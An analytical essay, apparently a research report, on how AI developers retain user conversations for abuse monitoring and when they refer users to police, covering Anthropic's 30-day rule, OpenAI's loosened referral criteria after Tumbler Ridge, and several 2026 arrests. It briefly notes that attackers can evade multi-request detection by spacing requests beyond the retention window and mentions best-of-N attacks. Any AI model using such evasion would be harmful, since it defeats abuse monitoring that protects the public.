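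Microsoft's customers may have to consult another company's retention rules. Microsoft offers Claude Fable 5 in 365 Copilot as a preview that an administrator has to switch on. Microsoft warns that when a model's provider requires data retention, the provider controls the storage and may process the data outside the customer's region.

### How the periods and exceptions changed

Anthropic has expanded its storage of flagged text and reduced its storage of scores. Its *Data input controls and audit* is an early, undated account, and a second Anthropic text dates from about 2024.

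| Anthropic's rule | Early text | About 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text, personal plans | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Flagged text, business products | 90 days | As long as enforcement required | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores | 7 years, all products | 7 years, all products | Up to 7 years, flagged chats |
| Feedback from users | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |

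Both older texts stated the two-year rule only for consumer products and test versions. By November 2025 it also appeared in the business version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For a business whose employee triggered a mistaken flag, two years is about eight times the original 90 days. The change from the 2024 text is less clear, because Anthropic then gave no limit for businesses. Two years is not a firm limit now either, since Anthropic may still keep conversations for as long as it needs to combat violations.

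The change to scores favours users. Anthropic used to keep the scores of every conversation for seven years, even those its classifiers rated harmless. It now applies that period to flagged chats, but does not say when it deletes the other scores. A score also reveals much less than the conversation. Business customers are probably worse off than under the early text if the monitoring flags them, and better off if it never does.

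OpenAI has kept its 30-day limit on storing API data for abuse monitoring but added an exception. Its *API data usage policies* (2023) promised to keep the data for "a maximum of 30 days", unless the law required longer. OpenAI now also allows itself to keep the logs longer when "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

Google has similarly reworded its stated purpose for using chats. In September, Google (2025) told people who had turned saving off that it still used their chats to "help keep Gemini safe and secure". By May, Google (2026) had changed this to helping to "protect Google, our users, and the public". The new wording goes beyond the product and could cover a threat to a stranger. Google may simply be describing an existing practice more accurately, but the change would let it do more without another amendment.

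### Who can have zero data retention

Zero data retention is available only to organisations that the developer approves. OpenAI also requires these organisations to accept additional requirements and take responsibility for ensuring that their users follow its policies. People on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans cannot get it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). When someone uses a model through another company's app, retention depends on what that company has arranged with the developer.

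Even for approved customers, the arrangement may not cover all data. Anthropic applies it to the API and to products that use the customer's API key, such as its programming tool Claude Code, but normally not to test products or Claude for Work. Anthropic keeps documents uploaded through its file service until the customer deletes them.

OpenAI calls zero data retention "a clear promise", but it can withdraw it from specific customers in two ways, with advance written notice. Under "Safety Retention", it can keep and read conversations that its classifiers flag, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Under "Private Retention", it can keep a customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. OpenAI can apply Private Retention without suspecting misuse.

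### The 30-day rule for covered models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. The 30-day retention rule took effect that day on every platform that sold either model. It affected only customers with zero data retention, who had to give up that arrangement to use the new models but could keep it for older ones.

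In a risk report that August, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still considered the rule essential to detecting attacks that span multiple requests. This makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such attack, from Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic also says that misuse of stolen logins is difficult to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

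The rule applies to models that Anthropic designates because they represent a "substantial step up" from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed two in June and six by November, after the release of versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic can change a designation, but the rule has no expiry date. If Anthropic keeps older models on the list as their abilities become ordinary, an exception for the most powerful models will gradually become the normal terms.

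### How the promised limits loosened

Anthropic softened several of its promises within weeks. The table compares *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which Anthropic published in June, with the text it was using by July.

| Subject | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Trust and safety purposes" | "To support our safety work" |
| When staff may read a conversation | If flagged for "potential serious harm", or if the customer asks in writing | Through a controlled route, for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
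| Copying by reviewers | Software prevents export, copying and downloading | No such promise |
| Storage beyond 30 days | For a safety investigation or legal duty | After an automated flag or for a legal duty |
| Record of each access | Tamper-proof log | Tamper-proof log |

The most important change is that in June Anthropic gave a complete list of reasons for reading a conversation, but since July it has given only one, introduced by "for example." Storing text after any flag also covers many more conversations than storing it for an investigation, because classifiers flag far more than staff investigate.

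Both versions give 9 June as the date the policy took effect, so the date would not alert a customer to the revision. The practice may have changed less than the wording, since the July text still referred readers to a technical white paper and Anthropic's software may still prevent copying. But a customer can hold the company only to its promises, which became weaker while the 30-day figure stayed the same. This revision fits Koops's idea of an imperceptible change better than the rule itself does.

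Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent. Its list of covered models still says that storing conversations for more than 30 days requires a safety investigation or a legal duty, but in October Anthropic was still allowing longer storage after an automated flag.

### Customers' objections

Microsoft, which sells access to Claude but also competes with Anthropic, was among the first to object. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft feared exposing customer data and corporate details. If Anthropic's systems flagged such material, its investigators might read it, and the company could keep it for two years.

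In lebovic's discussion thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter worried that an AI agent working on a program may send almost all of the program's code to the model. The commenter also objected to Anthropic's promise to delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases", arguing that the word "almost" left the company free to keep anything.

Regulated companies objected to the arrangement even when they accepted the security argument. A bank that gives its data to another supplier may have to notify its customers and change their contracts. The law may also restrict who can read privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. These companies wanted their own trained staff to do the human review, but did not necessarily oppose the review itself.

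On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system of customer-controlled storage. The company said it had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Web Services, this option lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse.

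Commentators disagreed about how much Anthropic had conceded. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company as backing away from the rule after pushback, which fits the temporary exemption. Before the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had argued that storage in a customer's own cloud would not be zero retention because a compulsory copy would still exist, a distinction that fits the permanent system.

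The permanent system, which entered public beta in November, allows fewer people to see the text. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. The alerts contain no prompts or replies. By contrast, in June AWS required customers to turn on data sharing with the provider before using Fable 5.

### Does the reason support the rule?

The need to connect separate requests does not explain why conversations should be kept for 30 days. Anthropic says only that detection requires "a meaningful period of time".

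OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. If the person asked about the weakness on day 1, remote access on day 10 and security tools on day 35, the number of questions the system could connect would depend on how long the conversations are kept.

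| Storage period | What the system can connect |
|---|---|
| 7 days | No two questions |
| 14 days | The first and second |
| 30 days | The first and second, then the second and third |
| 45 days | All three |

An attacker could evade any of these retention periods by waiting longer. But a best-of-N attack may send hundreds of variations within minutes, so storing conversations for a day would often be enough to detect it. Anthropic could justify its choice by publishing how many past cases it would have missed with 7 or 14 days of data. Without such figures, the most likely explanation for 30 days is that Anthropic already used that period for ordinary API customers. That is a reasonable administrative reason, but it is weak evidence that a shorter period would be unsafe.

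What type of data to keep is also an open question. Anthropic could keep its summaries of interactions for 30 days and delete the full text sooner. But a summary might omit a detail that later matters, and an investigator could not use it to check whether the model had misunderstood the user.

The main argument for including every customer is that a thief with a stolen login can misuse even an honest bank's account. But from September, Anthropic let selected customers use the same models without storage, which shows that it did not think the rule was essential for every customer. Anthropic could reply that an approved company using Claude internally exposes the model to fewer strangers than a company offering it to the public. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but the original rule treated them the same.

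OpenAI's Safety Retention is a narrower alternative because it affects only specific customers and keeps only flagged text. But OpenAI needs a reason to suspect a severe risk before it stores anything, so earlier requests may already be gone. The written notice would also warn a customer that was misusing the model. Storage controlled by the customer preserves the earlier requests, but it also keeps text from companies that nobody suspects.

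### Training on flagged conversations

Developers can also use stored conversations to improve the monitoring. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said that the company would not train its models on users' conversations without their agreement, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic could use these to train models for its trust and safety team. A conversation flagged by mistake could therefore be used for training without the user's agreement.

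In a later section of the same policy, Anthropic said that it separated flagged text from the user's ID and used the text to train both its safety classifiers and "internal generative models", which produce text. It could still reconnect the text to the user if it needed to enforce its rules.

There is a sound reason to train classifiers on flagged conversations, since correcting their mistakes can make them more accurate. Training on a thriller writer's innocent conversation, for example, may keep a classifier from flagging similar ones. But users can't opt out of this use, and the exception matters most to people whose conversations are sensitive enough to trigger a flag. It also gives the company a reason to keep conversations after it has decided whether to punish anyone.

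In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their ordinary chats. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) listed better models and better detection of scams and abuse among its reasons. If users agree, Anthropic may keep their chats for up to five years in a form that does not identify them. Anthropic now tells users that turning the setting off stops future training on their chats. It mentions no exception for flagged chats there, but refers users to its privacy policy for more information.

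For covered models, Anthropic promised at launch not to use the stored text to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. That promise did not clearly rule out training a safety classifier, which is arguably related to safety. The terms of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards prohibit using the text to train models or classifiers.

### The New York Times order

In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times had filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers in the case wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary API customers, most of whom had no connection to the dispute.

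OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but had to comply. It told users that the order did not affect whether it could train on their chats, which still depended on their settings. The parties later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to save new chats under it stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI then returned to its usual deletion periods but kept the material it had already preserved. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

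The order showed that conversations can be kept past a 30-day limit even when the developer has not changed its policy, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes an exception for legal duties. OpenAI had not widened its monitoring, and the court was not looking for misuse. Police and other authorities can also demand stored conversations, so deleting a chat protects the user only if the developer erases it before such a demand arrives.

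The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a similar order could cover the text of customers who previously had zero data retention. Keeping the copy in their own cloud accounts would give those customers more control over who reads it, but a court could still order them to preserve it or hand it over.

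## Why did the threshold for telling the police fall?

OpenAI sometimes shares a conversation with the police even when they haven't demanded it. In August 2025 it published a rule for referring dangerous users to the police, and by February 2026 it had loosened its criteria. The public learned of the change after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but OpenAI had probably made most of it before the shooting.

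### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the account's activity did not meet its standard for a police referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

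On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people, including six children, and then killed herself, according to rdnewsnow's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured. Before the shooting, local police had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it.

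OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. It gave the police that account too. A looser referral rule would not have helped OpenAI catch the second account, because reviewers can refer only the accounts that the monitoring finds.

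In early March OpenAI had still not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether in June 2025 OpenAI's leaders correctly applied a threshold that was too high, which would be a reason to lower it, or misapplied a reasonable one, which would not.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

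OpenAI published its rule for telling the police on 26 August 2025, in the middle of a long post about users in distress. OpenAI's vice president of global policy set out the next version in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). A public notice followed on 28 April.

| Version | Danger required | Must the user reveal the target, means and timing? | OpenAI's response |
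|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Not stated | "May refer" the case |
| February 2026 | "An imminent and credible risk" | No | Would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 |
| April 2026 | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | No | "We notify law enforcement" |

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" through every revision of its criteria. In October 2026 it was still describing its referrals as reports of imminent threats of violence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), a Chinese news report. But it has changed what it accepts as evidence of imminence. O'Leary explained the June 2025 decision by saying that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Under the looser criteria, a "potential risk of imminent violence" can be enough, so a reviewer can rely on a judgment about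 what the person might do, without pointing to a plan in the text of the conversation.

Two smaller edits also widen the rule. The April notice dropped "serious physical" from the description of the harm, so the rule, read literally, could cover a shove. The omission may be accidental, since OpenAI wrote in the same notice that it reserves in-depth investigations for signs of potentially serious harm. OpenAI also replaced "may refer" with "notify", which turns an option into something close to a commitment. OpenAI says the word "credible", which looks like a new limit, was already part of the standard in June 2025.

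OpenAI has not told users what a conversation must contain to lead to a referral, though it has named some things that aren't required. The April notice mentions "structured criteria" but does not list them.

OpenAI's August post also excluded self-harm, but the company made an exception for teenagers the next month. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reports that if a minor showed signs of distress, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* dates the announcement to September 2025. OpenAI had therefore begun to widen the August rule about five months before the shooting. The April notice mentions only harm to others as a ground for telling the police, but it does not repeat the exclusion of self-harm.

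### When the criteria changed

O'Leary's letter is vague about dates. She wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", and that "several months ago" it had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Her sentence about the more flexible criteria gives no date. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that its journalists had asked exactly when the changes took effect, after OpenAI failed to answer similar questions the day before.

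The letter came only 16 days after the shooting, so a change made several months before the letter cannot have been a response to the shooting. OpenAI may have made some final adjustments in those 16 days, which would be consistent with the letter. But if the looser criteria were largely in place by the end of 2025, then for weeks or months before the attack OpenAI had a banned account on record that met its new standard. It seems nobody applied the new criteria to the old flags.

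### What the ministers demanded

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February, where three other ministers joined him. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterwards that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported. Solomon complained that the company had not presented "substantial new safety protocols", according to Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa.

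O'Leary sent the letter two days later. Besides announcing that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, she promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence. Those thresholds determine which conversations reviewers see, and reviewers then apply a separate referral threshold to decide which of them to send to the police. If the automated systems passed on twice as many conversations and reviewers referred twice the share of them, referrals would quadruple. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI might raise or lower the automated thresholds.

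Solomon still wanted more clarity and did not rule out legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*. On 4 March he held a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked the company to reconsider, for every message it had flagged in the past year, whether to refer it to the RCMP. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that Altman had told Solomon the reassessments were already under way. OpenAI would not comment to Osman on the request and did not specifically confirm the plan to BetaKit.

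The demand follows from the case, since a second look at old flags might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar before the attack. It also applies the looser rule to people who wrote their messages under the stricter one. In March 2025, OpenAI had not yet published even the August rule, so some of these users could not have known what standard would apply to them.

Such a review would measure how far the threshold has fallen. It would apply different criteria to the same conversations, so any additional referrals would come from the looser rule. Comparing referral totals for 2025 and 2026 cannot show this, because the number of users and the accuracy of the classifiers also changed. OpenAI could publish the result as a single figure without identifying anyone.

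In April, Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). By then Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to Solomon, and was preparing a report on them.

### Did Anthropic drop a subpoena requirement?

In mid-2026 some users heard that Anthropic had lowered its own threshold. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* claimed that the company had replaced "the requirement for a formal legal subpoena" with a "good faith belief" standard, which would let it share conversations without a court order.

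The second half of that claim is true, but Anthropic's old policies do not support the first. Anthropic already said in its July 2023 privacy policy that it might disclose personal data "if we determine" that this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. It used the same words in February 2025, and ConductAtlas's side-by-side comparison of the January and July 2026 versions shows that they were still there in January. None of these clauses required a subpoena for such a disclosure.

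| Part of the clause | Until July 2026 | From 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's judgment | "If we determine" that disclosure is necessary | A "good-faith belief" that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" |
| Harm | To anyone's health and safety | Serious harm to any person or to property |
| Crime | Fraud or credit risk | Fraud or other illegal activity |
| Government requests | As required by law, including "in response to their requests or to assist in investigations" | Legal process or an "enforceable governmental request" |
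| Named recipients | Regulatory authorities and third parties | Government authorities, law enforcement and other third parties |

The revision widened the clause by adding property and "other illegal activity", which could include many acts that endanger nobody. It also narrowed the clause by requiring that harm be "serious" and government requests "enforceable". The old version ended with a general permission to disclose data wherever the law allowed it, so in practice the new one may permit little that the old one did not. In the same revision, Anthropic added the safety of the user "or that of any other person" to the purposes for which it uses data.

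The claim about subpoenas may come from Anthropic's separate policy on government requests, which mentions subpoenas and court orders, with an exception for emergencies involving "danger of death or serious physical injury". That policy never limited what Anthropic could report on its own initiative.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a summary for users of its personal plans, does not mention that the new clause names law enforcement. It says only that the company "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". The next revision, in September 2026, mainly concerned users in South Korea, and ConductAtlas still described disclosure to the police as based on a good-faith assessment.

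### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's privacy policy would allow the company to share data over almost any threat of violence, but it does not specify how serious or how close a danger must be before staff call the police. Anthropic does refer users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a woman in Florida, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa) reports two referrals within six weeks.

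Google's privacy notice for Gemini mentions protecting the public but doesn't specify how dangerous a user must seem before Google contacts the police. Canada's ministers initially questioned only OpenAI. At the end of February, they had not yet met with Google, Meta or Anthropic about the companies' rules but intended to, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

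OpenAI has received most of the criticism for moving its threshold, partly because it published one. Critics could see the change by comparing its April notice with its August post. Anthropic could start referring milder cases to the police without changing its privacy policy, and outsiders would have no published threshold to compare with its practice.

### Who decided, and under what pressure

No law required OpenAI to loosen its criteria. It made the decision itself, with advice from outside experts whom it did not name in the letter. When it published the August rule, the company already faced lawsuits and critical reporting about users who had come to harm. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes Ari Cohn, a lawyer at an American free speech group, who called the rule an "entirely predictable course correction". Other critics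 in the article predicted that the monitoring would expand under public, corporate and government pressure. Within six months OpenAI had loosened the rule, and a government was asking it to go further.

The change fits most of Koops's definition of function creep. Users could not have noticed it, because OpenAI disclosed it only when ministers were demanding an explanation. Whether it was a change of kind is more debatable. OpenAI could say that it still looks for imminent violence and has only become better at recognising it. But the new wording also allows it to report some people who have no plans for violence but seem likely to form them, which is different from reporting plans.

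The ministers' pressure probably did more to keep the threshold low than to lower it. OpenAI has now told a government in writing that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. It is unlikely to return to the old standard, because it would have to explain why it would again not report someone who went on to kill eight people.

None of the later texts narrows the rule. The review by experts may stop some weak referrals, but it also helped OpenAI justify the more flexible criteria. The best chance of a correction is the safety report OpenAI has promised for early 2027, with updates every six months. The report will include data and anonymised examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Users would learn more about the threshold from examples of cases just above and just below it than from another general description. OpenAI has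 already said it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but as Rijo noted, it gave no baseline.

### The case for a lower threshold

People who plan an attack have little reason to give a chatbot the date and address, so a rule that requires these details will miss people who are just as dangerous as the careless ones it catches. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring found the account as intended and employees recognised a possible danger, but the company did not pass the information on because the case fell short of its referral standard.

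A referral can also bring together facts held by different parties. OpenAI knew what Van Rootselaar had written but may not have known that the police had removed guns from her home, and the police did not know about the conversations. Each fact is more alarming alongside the other, and only a referral would have let someone see both. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the attack "could have been prevented". The evidence cannot establish this, because the police had already intervened several times and might not have acted differently after a call from OpenAI.

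Eby also argued that companies should have to meet a national minimum instead of choosing their own thresholds. In CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, he added that a clear threshold would protect companies from privacy complaints because they would be following the law. His argument supports a common rule more than a low one, since a legislature could set the minimum at OpenAI's old standard.

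Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, answered the objection that nobody expects an email provider to report its customers. She said chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which can be deadly "in the wrong hands". An email service only carries a message, whereas a chatbot replies and may encourage the person who wrote it. That gives the developer some responsibility for what happens next, but it is an even better reason to change how the chatbot replies.

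### The case against it

OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal two reasons for restraint, privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Some of Al-Sibai's sources warned that armed officers can make a mental health crisis more dangerous, and Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed during such a crisis earlier in 2025. Many of the people most likely to write alarming things without a clear plan are ill, so a rule that no longer requires a plan will send the police to more of them.

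Geist told BetaKit that mandatory lower standards could harm privacy. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that whoever assesses a chat has only "fragments of language detached from the person's real-world circumstances". Supporters of referral can reply that the police are able to look into those circumstances, but the person would then face an investigation, and its consequences, because of a company's guess.

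The Tumbler Ridge case also makes the looser rule look more accurate than it is, because everyone now knows what the user did later. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers see 500 accounts like this one in a year, and that one of the users later kills somebody (both numbers are invented). If the rule is loose enough for reviewers to refer that user, they will also refer the other 499 unless they can tell them apart. That may be difficult, since about a dozen employees discussed a single account in June 2025 and did not agree.

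A lower threshold is also easier to abuse. Al-Sibai raised the danger of swatting, in which someone provokes a police raid on another person by making threats in their name. Under a strict rule, the impostor has to invent a convincing plan with a target and a date, but a few days of violent fantasies might be enough under a flexible one. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, was worried about confidentiality instead. Criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes, and they cannot treat what they type into an AI system as confidential if the system might report it.

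Cheon and colleagues' exception for unstated plans is a compromise, because a reviewer must still confirm both intent and a realistic possibility of an attack. OpenAI's rule also doesn't require details of a plan, but unlike the exception, the rule in the April notice doesn't require a finding of intent. If OpenAI had used Cheon and colleagues' test in June 2025, its employees would at least have known that they were disagreeing about whether Van Rootselaar meant what she wrote and whether she could get a gun.

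## What does reporting users catch, and what does it cost?

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It announced the figure on 30 October and said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Four cases from 2026, in Brazil, San Francisco, Florida and Israel, show some of what can happen after a company or a chatbot conversation brings someone to the attention of the police. As of the latest reports, no court had convicted anyone in these cases.

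### What the figure of 200 leaves out

Rijo pointed out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. OpenAI also gave no figures for earlier quarters or for the total number of flags. Its reviewers would have reported one in ten flagged accounts if they read 2,000, but one in a thousand if they read 200,000, which would suggest much stricter selection.

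It is unclear even what OpenAI counts as one referral. It might count two if it tells both the FBI and a local police force about the same person, or one if it reports several accounts together.

OpenAI is more precise about its other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency*, for example, lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. If the rates of volunteered reports and emergency requests both held steady, OpenAI would volunteer about 14 reports for every emergency request it received.

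To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian case and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can be dangerous, but it is not the same as planning an attack. OpenAI chose these two cases, which make up at most 1 percent of the total.

### A farmer in Brazil

In June 2026 police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. Investigators say he looked into poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai* (Jornal Pequeno, 2026). He allegedly discussed his plans, including plans to attack police officers, with ChatGPT over two months. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. *FBI emite alerta e Polícia Civil prende pai* (Bezerra, 2026)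 reported the arrest on 26 June.

The farmer spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August he went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes his release to a delay in the investigation, so the release did not clear him.

The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could change how his messages should be read. A question about poison is less incriminating if the user and the model were working on a crime novel than if the model had refused to help and the user kept asking. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reported that specialists question the limits of such evidence and stress the need to examine the whole conversation. OpenAI says its reviewers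 read flagged messages in context, so the company may have judged the farmer on more of the conversation than it gave investigators.

It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI acted. The conversations lasted two months, but the published accounts do not establish when the first flag appeared or when a person first read it.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The San Francisco Standard obtained the police report, which Brinsa summarises in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The user told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

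About 90 hours passed between the message and the call to the police. Anthropic may have spent that time investigating, or perhaps nobody read the flag until after the weekend. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked "as intended", but if the threat was real, the man had more than three days to act on it.

Unusually, the company making the referral was also the alleged target. Its staff had reason to be nervous. Within days, a man entered its lobby and threatened that one of its executives would die, and guards had to stop him. The case is therefore little evidence of how quickly Anthropic would report a threat against a stranger.

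The second referral came about six weeks after the first. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and a review team read them because they were so severe and then told the police. Anthropic has not confirmed this account, and the published details do not include the time of the referral.

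Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony punishable in Florida by up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude like a "diary".

The remark does not prove that she was harmless, since people can write real plans in a diary. But someone who thinks nobody will read her words is not trying to frighten anyone with them. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. A court may have to decide whether a conversation with a machine meets that requirement because the developer's monitoring lets staff read it.

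### An arrest in Katzrin

In November 2026 Israeli police arrested a 41-year-old man from Katzrin, in the north, after learning that he had threatened his wife in a conversation with a chatbot. *המזימה לרצוח את אשתו נחשפה, אחרי ששיתף את ה-AI* (קראוס, 2026) quotes messages that the police released. The man allegedly told the chatbot that he would load his gun and kill his wife unless it told him how to take away her freedom without bloodshed. He also allegedly boasted that he could kill her family without any police force recognising it as murder. He then told the chatbot to delete the conversation.

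The police seized a gun that he owned legally. His wife told them that he had also threatened her directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife*. On 29 November the authorities indicted him on two counts of making threats but did not charge him with attempted murder.

Of the four accusations, this one has the strongest published support, because the wife's testimony does not depend on interpreting a chat. The alert may have brought the police to a woman in danger who had not called them herself. The chat may matter less as evidence in court, though, since the charges could rest on what the man said to her.

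Reports conflict about which company's product he used. NEWSru.co.il's *Житель севера Израиля рассказал ChatGPT о планах убить жену и был задержан* (2026) named ChatGPT. Israelinfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* reported the alert came from an "international" body, which it presumed was OpenAI. But זמן ישראל's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026) named Anthropic's Claude. The police have not explained how the conversation reached them.

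### Why success is hard to measure

Three days after the Brazilian farmer left custody, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026) credited ChatGPT in its Croatian headline with preventing the boy's murder, though no court had convicted the father. The arrest may have saved the child's life if the man meant to kill him, but it prevented nothing if he was venting. The visible result in either case is a living boy and an arrested father, so the outcome doesn't show which he was doing.

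A conviction would not always show whether the accused would have carried out the threat. The Florida and Katzrin charges concern the threats themselves, so a court could convict without deciding that.

A company that wants to avoid bad publicity also has a reason to report more people, whether or not the extra referrals help. When a company decides against a referral and the user later kills people, as in Tumbler Ridge, the decision becomes international news, but hardly anyone else hears about it when the police visit a harmless person and leave.

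Researchers could test whether reporting users prevents killings by comparing users a company reported with similar users who fell just short of its threshold, but killings are so rare that the study would take decades. Suppose that one in 500 such users would kill someone if not reported, and that a referral halves the risk to one in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. At 800 referrals a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, it would take 29 years to collect the reported group.

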